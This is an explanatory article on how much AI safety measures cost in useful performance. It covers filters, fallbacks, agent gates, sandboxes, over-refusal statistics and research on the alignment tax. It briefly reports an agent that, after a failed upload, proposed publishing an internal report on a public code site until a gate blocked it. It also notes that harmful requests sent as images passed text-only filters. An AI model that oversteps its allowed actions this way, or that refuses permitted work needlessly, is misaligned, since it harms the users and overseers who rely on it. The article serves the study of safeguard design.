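# Measuring what AI safety measures cost in useful performance

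## What a safety layer is and what it can cost

A safety layer is anything added to an AI model to prevent harm, whether by training or by a separate filter, gate or fallback around it. Companies that release models train them to decline dangerous requests, filter what users send and what the model writes, and restrict what the model may do when it operates software on its own. These protections can also interfere with harmless work. A nurse who asks about a toxin may get a refusal, or a programming assistant may stop forty times in an afternoon to ask for permission. The capability cost of a safety layer is the drop it causes in useful performance on legitimate tasks, compared with the same system without the layer. Researchers and developers disagree about how large this cost is and whether it can be avoided.

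### The kinds of safety layer

Safety training changes the model itself. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual next stages, in which the model imitates good answers or learns from pairs of answers where people preferred one. The result is a chatbot that declines, for example, to help forge a prescription. The refusal comes from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that produce everything else the model writes, not from a separate program. If the model also declines a harmless request, such as how to "kill" a frozen program, that is called a false refusal.

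A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the traffic to and from the main model and flags what looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters for Anthropic's Claude models, describes one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of allowed and disallowed content and trains the classifiers on examples generated from it. A filter that looks for bioweapons work may also react to the vocabulary when a user pastes in blood-test results and asks what they mean. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), users of Claude Fable 5, a model the company launched in June 2026, should now run into the filter far less often on everyday questions, including those about lab results and symptoms.

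Trained refusals and filters are separate layers that work together, so removing one leaves the other in place. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, OpenAI lets some approved security professionals use its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the usual filter, but the model itself still declines certain requests, such as testing the defences of a live production system.

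When a filter flags a request, the system can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model, called a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a fallback in which the user sees a notice, then an answer from one of the company's Opus models, labeled with the model's name. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The filter also checks files, search results and stored memory, so a student who asks an innocent question can trigger it by attaching an article. At OpenAI, some biology and cybersecurity requests go through extra checks, and the user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model.

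Agents, which are models that plan and call tools, need other protections because they can do harm by acting as well as by writing. A gate checks each action an agent proposes and allows, blocks or replaces it before it takes effect. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built gates for a simulated airline-booking agent. Before the agent cancels a reservation, a short piece of ordinary code looks up the fare class, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. If the airline's rules forbid the cancellation, the gate rejects it and gives a reason, and the agent can try something else. Otherwise, the call runs unchanged.

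An approval prompt leaves the same decision to a person, as when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks before it runs a command. A sandbox sets limits in advance on what the agent can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which the agent can modify files only in its working folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy.

OpenAI advises developers of security agents to use all of these together and to "fail closed", so that nothing sensitive runs when the check is unavailable. Reddy and colleagues instead put usefulness ahead of safety when one of their gates crashes. They let the action through because they did not want bugs in the gate to stop legitimate work.

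### Leaving the task alone

Ideally, a safety layer would change only the unsafe steps and leave the user's goal, the model and the tools the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a close example from inside the company. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and proposed to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic gate denied that step and asked the user what to do next, leaving the goal, the model and the tools unchanged.

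Most layers fall short of this because of how they work. A fallback switches to a different model. A sandbox removes some tools, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that anything needing network or host access breaks the sandbox's isolation. Safety training changes the model for every task, including tasks with no unsafe step. A gate has the best chance, but only if its rule is right. Reddy and colleagues audited their gates and found that all 161 of one gate's blocks were for real violations, compared with 5% of another's.

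### Ability lost, ability withheld, and overhead

A model has lost an ability when it can no longer do the task, however the user phrases the request. Safety training is usually the suspected cause, because the updates that make a model safer can also disturb weights that support its general skills. Sun and colleagues treat this as one important mechanism among several.

Ability is withheld when the model could do the task but something stops it. Anthropic's Fable 5 is an unusually clear example because Anthropic released the same underlying model to a small group of vetted users as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Anything Mythos 5 can do that Fable 5 cannot is therefore withheld rather than lost. Safeguards can withhold a large amount of ability in the affected fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level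 science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when independent testers counted refusals as failures.

Overhead is the delay, computing power, approvals and retries that a layer adds even when the work gets done. For filters, *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates it from 1,000 pairs of requests and responses in real traffic by counting the tokens (fragments of words) that each classifier would read and write. The first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how the large companies screen traffic, gives a figure of roughly 1% for a later version.

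Approvals take human time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions when an automatic gate replaces approval prompts. Retries are easier to overlook. An agent that is refused will often propose something else, and each new proposal requires another run of the model. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) includes these extra runs in its mathematics. Some of the overhead is money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter stops before the model has produced any output, a policy meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filter.

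For the first two costs there is a simple formula, with both scores taken on the same legitimate tasks:

capability cost = score without the layer − score with the layer

If a model completes 150 of 200 harmless tasks without a filter and 140 with it, the filter lowers its completion rate from 75% to 70%, a loss of 5 percentage points. Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax, the capability a model loses through safety training, with the same subtraction. They take the model's score on a general set of tests before safety training and subtract its score on the same tests afterwards.

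The formula does not separate ability lost from ability withheld. To tell them apart, someone has to check whether the model got the ten missing tasks wrong or never got to answer them. The formula also leaves out overhead, unless the test limits time or money. It rightly has no term for safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, argues for reporting capability and safety as separate layers of evidence, since a single combined score can hide a change in either.

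The capability cost can be negative. Reddy and colleagues ran their airline agent on 50 tasks, five times each, with and without the gates, keeping everything else the same. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, the success rate rose from 29.6% without the gates to 42.0% with them, a capability cost of minus 12.4 points. The agent had been making forbidden changes to bookings that no tool flagged as errors, and the gates blocked some of them. The gain depends on the setting. The airline test counts a forbidden change as a failed task, and the gates added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced the shop's rules.

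### False blocks, misses and rare harms

Any filter or gate makes two kinds of mistake. A false block stops a legitimate request or action, and a miss lets a harmful one through. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests or actions that are stopped, and the miss rate is the share of harmful ones that get through. Engineers also call these the false-positive and false-negative rates.

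Many filters score how harmful a request looks and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means the filter misses fewer harmful requests but blocks harmless ones more often. Each threshold gives a miss rate and a false-block rate, and this pair is called the filter's operating point. Anthropic describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway to be surer of catching the harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter than in any earlier launch, knowing that the filter would block harmless requests more often.

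Anthropic reports both error rates for the gate in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier replaces the human approver. A quick first pass, instructed to lean towards blocking, falsely blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second pass then reasons about whatever the first one flagged. With both passes, false blocks drop to 0.4% and misses rise to 17%. Adding the second pass trades more misses for fewer false blocks, just as moving a threshold would. The false-block rate is based on 10,000 tool calls by employees, but the miss rate is based on only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, so 17% is about nine actions.

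People who review permission prompts can also miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic had an outside firm insert one clearly dangerous command into the permission prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the automatic gate. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer would, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, the decline over a session suggests that constant approval requests reduce the safety they are supposed to provide.

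Neither rate means much without the other. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes two text filters that blocked none of 100 harmful requests when the requests arrived as images. The filters also blocked none of 200 harmless requests presented the same way, because they process only text and nothing in the images reached them. The first result alone would have looked like very poor detection. On ordinary text, the same filters blocked harmful requests 80 to 87 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless ones.

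The same caution applies when a filter intervenes less often. Anthropic's August 2026 update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) later reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Anthropic says in the August announcement that it retrained the biology filter on a more detailed constitution and checked that the filter still generally triggers on harmful content, but it gives no miss rate from before or after. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the drop in biology fallbacks came from the filter better distinguishing harmful from harmless content and how much came from it letting more through overall.

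When harmful requests are rare, even a good filter blocks mostly legitimate ones, because there are so many more of them to get wrong. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of those and falsely blocks 1% of the rest will stop 95 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. More than 99% of the requests it stops are legitimate, about 105 for every harmful one. *Exstill* gives a false-block rate of 0.05% for a recent Anthropic system. At that rate, the same traffic would produce about 500 false blocks, still about five for each harmful request stopped.

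Small error rates also add up within a single task. If an agent submits 200 harmless actions to a gate that falsely blocks 0.4% of them, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is about 55%. The effect on the task depends on how the system handles a block. In Claude Code, the agent usually retries once and finds another way. If every block ended the session, more than half of such tasks would fail.

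### Where the disagreement lies

There are four main views of how safety measures affect capability. Some researchers hold that training a model to be safe makes it worse at other things, a real loss known as the alignment tax. Others hold that safety measures barely reduce capability if developers aim them well. A third view is that average scores hide the loss, because it falls on a minority of legitimate users, such as biologists and security engineers. Finally, some researchers who draw on control theory hold that minimal intervention can be defined exactly, so one can prove that a gate is maximally permissive, meaning that it allows every action that any safe rule could allow.

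They disagree about what a safeguarded model should be compared with and whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer. They also disagree about whether the rule that forbids the least also disrupts the work least, and whether anyone can specify the forbidden actions precisely enough that a rule stops those and nothing else.

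## The view that safety training costs capability

Safety training changes the weights that all of a model's skills depend on. A neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. On this view, the alignment tax is an example of that effect. The argument rests mainly on measurements. Several teams have found losses in different models, using different training methods, and the fixes they tried usually had drawbacks too.

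### From a worry to a measurement

People discussed an "alignment tax" before anyone had measured it. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, the term was first recorded in an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano wanted a name for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply as competent as possible, which he described as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The term covered more than a drop in test scores. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano's post linking to the talk, the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety". Yudkowsky's 2017 page, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* lists as further reading, is about the extra development time that alignment needs.

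Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for an alignment tax in language models with between 13 million and 52 billion weights. They tested a very light intervention, placing a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each task, and compared scores with and without it. On two programming tests, the small models did significantly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, but the two largest did noticeably better. On Lambada, a language-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size, and the loss remained when the team trained the prompt's effect into the weights. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did. They headed this section "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and warned that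 more intensive interventions could still reduce performance.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They first trained the model to imitate answers written by hired workers. The workers then ranked several of its answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made GPT-3 worse at several standard language tests. The team reversed much of the decline by mixing in more of the web text and books on which GPT-3 had originally trained. The scores below are for the largest model, with 175 billion weights, when the prompt included a few worked examples.

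| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The repair worked less well when the prompt included no worked examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the RLHF model 13.1 and the repaired model 15.2. Mixing in the old text also doubled the training time. Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on their smallest model, a stronger penalty for drifting from GPT-3's original behavior. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore the scores.

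These figures, the best known for an alignment tax, mostly measure the performance lost by making a model helpful. Ouyang and colleagues say they prioritized helpfulness in the training data. In one of their published samples, InstructGPT answers a request for advice on shoplifting with detailed tips, while the original GPT-3 does not answer it at all. The losses also fell on tests that had little to do with how customers used the model. Classification and question answering, which make up much of such tests, accounted for about 18% of customers' prompts. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

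In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, later separated three costs that people had been grouping together: a performance tax (the model does worse at something), a development tax (researchers' time, computing power and pay for human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax (the delay before release). He guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by late 2022 OpenAI could do it in three because it could reuse much of the code and data.

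Leike also proposes measuring lost performance by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to get back to the old score. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This converts lost ability into overhead, which a company can compare with its other expenses. The conversion only works if someone or something can pick out the better answer and if extra attempts help, which they won't when the model has lost an ability altogether.

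Competition is the reason to worry about even a small tax. If two companies have equally good models and one gives up some performance for safety, customers who need that performance have a reason to leave. Leike thinks a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, although he notes that the products also differed in other ways. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable where nobody is competing for customers, as when AI systems do alignment research.

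In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked capability loss during training. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, a reward model picked the best, and the model trained on that one. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

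The team then compared remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. All of them reduced the loss, and all of them gave up some of the reward. The best was also one of the simplest, which was to average the weights from before and after RLHF:

averaged weights = (1 − a) × weights before + a × weights after

With a = 0.5, every weight ends up halfway between its old and new values. This gave a better balance of reward and retained skill than nearly every other method. It also beat the InstructGPT method of mixing in original training text on two of three benchmarks, even when Lin and colleagues used up to four times as much of that text as preference data. They suspect this was still too little, since it covered only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

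None of these standard remedies removed the tax without lowering the reward, which supports the view that the tax is real. But Lin and colleagues also found that averaging only the lower layers of the network, which handle more basic features of language, improved both the reward and the language test results, so the two goals did not conflict in at least those layers.

### Reasoning models

The largest recorded losses come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave three of these models a short course of safety training and measured their reasoning and harmfulness before and after. The models were s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, which other teams had built by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot to reason.

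They used two training sets, each pairing 1,000 harmful requests with responses. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, the model's "thinking" is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other set, a sample from the existing SafeChain collection, each answer follows long reasoning about who might be asking, why, and what harm could result. Training made five passes through either set, which took ten to fifteen minutes for s1.1-32B on eight graphics processors.

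To measure harmfulness, the researchers put 1,000 new harmful questions to each model and had another model judge the answers. They measured reasoning with AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (a broader mathematics test). The results for s1.1-32B, in percent, were as follows.

| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
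| Original chatbot | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then short refusals (DirectRefusal) | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then worked-out answers (SafeChain) | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals all but eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving it worse than before it learned to reason. Training on worked-out answers lowered the score by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original chatbot. The table also shows that learning to reason had more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Supporters of this view can fairly say that, in this experiment at least, safety training and reasoning training each undid some of the other's gains.

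The two training sets produced different levels of safety, so comparing the losses directly makes the short refusals look slightly worse than they were. Dividing each loss by the reduction in harmful answers helps correct for this. Short refusals reduced reasoning by about 0.52 points for each point of harm removed, and worked-out answers by about 0.24, so the loss from short refusals was still roughly twice as large. The short refusals may also have had an advantage on the harm test, since DirectRefusal and the test questions both derive from a dataset called BeaverTails.

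The short refusals may have done so much damage because training on a thousand copies of the same one-line thought teaches a model to stop reasoning, on mathematics problems as well as on dangerous requests, while training on long examples preserves its reasoning. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but they offer a related conjecture that a model loses less capability when trained on text that resembles its own. SafeChain's answers came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model in the experiment lost only 1.0 point on GPQA after training on them. Its rate of harmful answers didn't fall much either, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

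Evidence from other studies is mixed. SafeChain's creators reported that training on it could improve reasoning on some benchmarks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. The length of the reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the similarity of DirectRefusal's examples to one another may matter more.

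It is also unclear how much of the drop in reasoning performance reflects lost ability, rather than ability the models kept but did not use. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the retrained models refused to answer the benchmark questions, or how long their reasoning was. A model trained to respond "I should not answer this question!" might give that response to a geometry problem it could solve. One of their examples shows both possibilities. They asked s1.1-32B for "the f word" in Spanish, which they count as a harmful question, and it found one after a long search through its vocabulary. After training on SafeChain, the model still tried to answer but wrongly concluded that Spanish has no such word, and after training on DirectRefusal, it refused.

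Training LIMO-32B on SafeChain weakened its reasoning without making it safer. Its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. This suggests that some of the damage comes from the retraining itself, regardless of what the examples teach. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much by retraining a model in the same way on 1,000 harmless examples.

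Their training method was also crude. It used only harmful requests, with no ordinary tasks mixed in to protect other skills, and relied on imitation alone. The final stage of DeepSeek's own training for R1 used reinforcement learning to improve harmlessness and reasoning together, and Huang and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to such methods. Their experiment is good evidence that careless safety training can badly damage a model's reasoning in a few minutes, but much weaker evidence of how much capability a company with a large safety team has to give up.

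Some researchers treat a loss of capability from safety training as inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, and adds that the known remedies still leave a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as the score before safety training minus the score after, using reasoning scores, so a model whose scores don't drop has a tax of zero. The second definition is better because it leaves open whether a loss occurs. Developers of several newer training methods report little or no loss, and under the survey's definition those results could hardly count as evidence that the tax is avoidable.

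### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Safety training might also do damage that accuracy scores don't measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) found in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that alignment training severely worsens calibration. The models became overconfident, and their outputs became less varied.

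Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly both before and after training, but its average confidence rises from 75% to 95%. The usual method, subtracting one score from the other, shows no loss of capability. But a doctor or engineer who uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would still be worse off, because the 50 wrong answers now look much like the 150 right ones. If anything, the benchmark figures above understate the loss in useful performance.

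But Hu and colleagues also averaged the weights from before and after alignment, as Lin and colleagues had, and consistently found mixtures that were more accurate than either original model and recovered much of the lost calibration. If a mixture beats both of the models it came from, at least some of the alignment tax was due to where training stopped, and developers can avoid that part.

### A geometry of the tax

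None of these experiments explains why safety training would harm some skills and not others. Young (2026) proposes a mathematical theory to explain this in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* If the theory is right, developers could work out which skills are at risk before they begin safety training.

While a model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, often several thousand, that can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Some evidence supports this. For instance, Arditi and colleagues found earlier that refusal lies approximately along a single direction.

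Young therefore represents safety as an arrow of length one, and moving the point along the arrow makes the model safer. Each capability also has an arrow, which points in the direction where a small step most improves the score on that task. Safety training can move the point by at most a distance B, the change budget. The budget stands for the penalty that developers usually impose during training to keep a model from drifting too far from its earlier behavior. The safety gain is how far the point moves along the safety arrow, and the capability change is how far it moves along the capability arrow.

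The cost depends on the angle between the two arrows, α. If they are at right angles, training can move the point along the safety arrow without moving it along the capability arrow at all. Otherwise, any movement straight along the safety arrow also changes the capability. Young measures this overlap by projecting the safety arrow onto the capability arrow, like a shadow, and squaring the length of the shadow. The result is the tax rate. With a single capability it is:

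tax rate = (cos α)²

A rate of 0 means that the arrows are perpendicular, and a rate of 1 that they lie along the same line. Young then proves a formula for the frontier, the largest safety gain that is possible for any given change in capability:

safety gain = capability change × cos α + sin α × √(B² − capability change²)

Take an angle of 60 degrees. The cosine is 0.5, so the tax rate is 0.25. If training ignores capability and spends the whole budget on safety, the safety gain is B, the most that is possible. If capability has to stay exactly where it was, the first term of the formula is zero and the second is B × sin 60°, or about 0.87B. So 87% of the full safety gain is available at no capability change, even though the tax rate is 25%. (This is a distance along the safety arrow, and does not mean 87% fewer harmful answers.)

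As the number of capabilities to protect grows, less of the safety gain can be had without changing any of them. In general, this part of the gain is B × √(1 − tax rate), where the tax rate now measures how much of the safety arrow lies in the space that all the capability arrows span. If three capabilities are at right angles to one another and each is at 60 degrees to safety, their tax rates add up to 0.75, and only half of the full safety gain is available without changing any of them.

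Young also considers how model size affects the overlap between features. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so it cannot keep all of them at right angles, and some unrelated features overlap only because they share the space. A larger model has more room to separate these. Other features overlap because the tasks have something in common, and no amount of extra room would separate them. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulation, such as modeling what the reader believes and anticipating objections.

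The tax rate therefore splits into two parts:

tax rate = irreducible part + part due to crowding

Under Young's assumptions, the crowding part averages m/d, where m is the number of capabilities not inherently related to safety and d is the number of dimensions. With 40 such capabilities and 4,000 dimensions it is 0.01, and doubling the dimensions halves it. But if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, the crowding part doesn't shrink. Young predicts that in larger models the tax on arithmetic and translation should fall towards zero, while the tax on chemistry and persuasive writing should level off above zero. On this account, people who expect larger models to solve the problem could be right about the first two tasks, and people who don't could be right about the other two.

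### Testing the theory

The tax rate is flawed because squaring the projection removes its sign, so the same rate can describe a loss or a gain. The two arrows point partly the same way at 60 degrees and partly opposite ways at 120 degrees, but the tax rate is 0.25 in both cases. Putting three values of the capability change into Young's formula shows the difference.

| Capability change | Largest safety gain at 60° | Largest safety gain at 120° |
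|---|---|---|
| −0.5B | 0.50B | 1.00B |
| 0 | 0.87B | 0.87B |
| +0.5B | 1.00B | 0.50B |

When the safety and capability directions are 120 degrees apart, achieving the full safety gain lowers capability by half a unit per unit of budget, which is what people normally mean by a tax. At 60 degrees, it raises capability by the same amount. The safety gain available without changing capability is the same at both angles, so the theory gets that amount right whether maximizing safety lowers or raises capability.

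Young mistakenly describes an angle of zero as the hardest case, with an unavoidable trade-off. At zero degrees the formula reduces to safety gain = capability change, so the two rise together. The hardest case is 180 degrees. Young's "negative tax" result, in which better capability helps safety, does keep the sign of the cosine. The simplest remedy would be to report the cosine instead of its square, which loses the sign.

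Young's theory also has difficulty explaining what happens when developers average a model's weights from before and after alignment. It treats the averaged model as a point on a straight line between the two originals, so its capability should fall between theirs. But Hu and colleagues consistently found averages that were more accurate than both. A straight line cannot produce a peak in the middle, so for changes this large the space must be curved in some way that the theory leaves out. Young says that the analysis holds only near the starting model and that the safety and capability directions may rotate as the model changes further.

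Young shows that the theory fits several earlier findings, including the success of weight averaging, but presents this as illustration, not evidence, because any theory with an adjustable overlap between safety and capability would fit them too. One of these findings, which Young attributes to Huang and colleagues, is that safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities. Young explains this by a smaller angle between reasoning and safety, but Huang and colleagues tested only reasoning, so their results cannot show that it suffers more than other abilities.

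Ouyang and colleagues published InstructGPT results for three model sizes, which allow a rough check of Young's prediction that the tax on translation will shrink as models grow. RLHF without the repair lowered French-to-English translation scores by 9.7 points in the smallest model, 5.5 in the middle one and 13.4 in the largest, again with worked examples in the prompt. Contrary to the prediction, the largest model lost the most, and it also lost the most on SQuADv2 and DROP. This is not a fair test, since a larger model had higher scores to lose and the team did not train all three sizes in exactly the same way. Askell and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programming, where small models got worse and large ones improved, but their intervention was only a prompt.

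A proper test would follow a procedure that Young proposes but did not carry out. Before safety training, researchers would locate the safety direction and the directions for a range of tasks inside a model, then calculate how much each task direction overlaps with the safety direction. If the theory is right, performance should fall the most on the tasks with the greatest overlap after safety training. The researchers would need to keep the sign of each overlap, because otherwise they could predict the largest losses for tasks that safety training improves.

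## The view that well-aimed safety measures cost almost nothing

Some researchers accept that safety training has damaged models but blame the methods used. Training a model to imitate a thousand copies of the same refusal is crude. A developer who chooses the training data, weight updates and filters more carefully might get the same safety and lose very little performance. The best evidence for this view comes from comparing how much of a model's other ability is preserved by methods that reach similar levels of safety.

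### Whether large models escape the tax

Researchers initially hoped that the problem would go away as models grew. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, hired workers tried to provoke bad answers, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful of two replies. The researchers then compared each trained model with its raw version on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language prediction.

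RLHF made the small models much worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their raw versions on questions without worked examples, and about as well on questions with them. RLHF also improved the programming of models already specialized in code. Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses" and warned that research on small models alone could mislead people about large ones. They suspect that large models gain because they forget less when they learn something new.

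Part of the bonus probably comes simply from training the model to be helpful. A raw model only continues text, and helpfulness training teaches it to answer questions. That would raise scores most when there are no worked examples to show the model what to do, which is where the gains appeared. Because the team trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, the comparison does not show how much harmlessness training alone lowers performance.

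Sun and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of size. They took three sizes of the Qwen2.5 chatbot, which could already follow instructions, and trained them to refuse harmful requests. All three then scored lower on IFEval, a test of following instructions. When the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the loss shrank with size, from 6.5 points at 0.5 billion weights to 2.2 at 3 billion and 1.1 at 7 billion. When they learned by imitating refusals, the losses were 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, so the largest model lost the most. All three are smaller than the models in which the Anthropic team found a gain. But OpenAI's 175-billion-weight InstructGPT and the 32-billion-weight reasoning models in *Safety Tax* also lost a good deal, so size alone does not prevent such losses.

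### Steering updates around existing skills

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, a program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the loss (the error on the training examples) fastest. It then moves the weights the opposite way. A step that lowers the loss on safety examples may raise the loss on factual questions. Projection methods are designed to remove the part of each safety step that raises the loss on factual questions.

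Sun and colleagues call their version orthogonal gradient projection. They run 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of factually accurate ones through the model and compute a reference gradient for each set. From every safety gradient they then subtract the part that lies along the reference gradients, which leaves a direction perpendicular to both. This protects the reference skills because, for a small step,

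change in skill loss ≈ skill gradient · step

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If the step is perpendicular to the skill gradient, the sum is zero.

Take a model with only two weights, a skill gradient of (4, 3), a safety gradient of (−10, 5) and a step size of 0.01. The ordinary safety step is −0.01 × (−10, 5) = (0.1, −0.05). It changes the two losses as follows:

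safety loss: −10 × 0.1 + 5 × (−0.05) = −1.25

skill loss: 4 × 0.1 + 3 × (−0.05) = +0.25

The model becomes safer and worse at the skill. To project, first shorten the skill gradient to length one, which gives (0.8, 0.6). The safety gradient extends −10 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = −5 along this direction. Subtracting −5 × (0.8, 0.6) from (−10, 5) leaves (−6, 8), and the new step is (0.06, −0.08):

safety loss: −10 × 0.06 + 5 × (−0.08) = −1.00

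skill loss: 4 × 0.06 + 3 × (−0.08) = 0

The projected step keeps 80% of the safety improvement without changing the skill. In Young's geometry, this is the safety gain available without changing capability.

The zero holds only to first order, so it ignores any curve in the loss. Suppose the skill loss also rises by 5 times the square of the step's length. A projected step of length 0.1 then raises the skill loss by 0.05. Two steps of half the length, with the skill gradient recomputed before the second, would raise it by about half as much for roughly the same safety gain. Sun and colleagues therefore recompute the reference gradients every 5 steps when training on preference pairs and every 30 when training by imitation. When they computed the gradients only once, the protection failed. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 3.3% before preference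 training. Afterward, it scored 1.6% without projection, 3.4% with regularly updated projection, and 1.5% with projection based on gradients computed only once.

The projection also removes any part of a safety step that would have improved a skill, so this method rules out gains in performance as well as losses.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect what happens inside the model instead. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by a table of weights, W. The team runs 1,000 examples of common-sense instructions, mathematics and code through the model and records what enters each layer, a collection called K. The null space of K consists of the directions that these inputs do not use. Projecting the safety gradient into that space produces an update Δ for which ΔK = 0, and so

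(W + Δ)K = WK

Using the numbers from the earlier example, let (4, 3) now be a protected input and (2, 1) a row of weights, so that the output is 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 11. The ordinary step changes the weights to (2.1, 0.95) and the output to 11.25. The projected step changes the weights to (2.06, 0.92), and the output is still 11. For an input at right angles to the protected one, such as (−3, 4), the projected step changes the output from −2 to −2.5. If dangerous requests produce inputs like that, safety training can still change the outputs for them.

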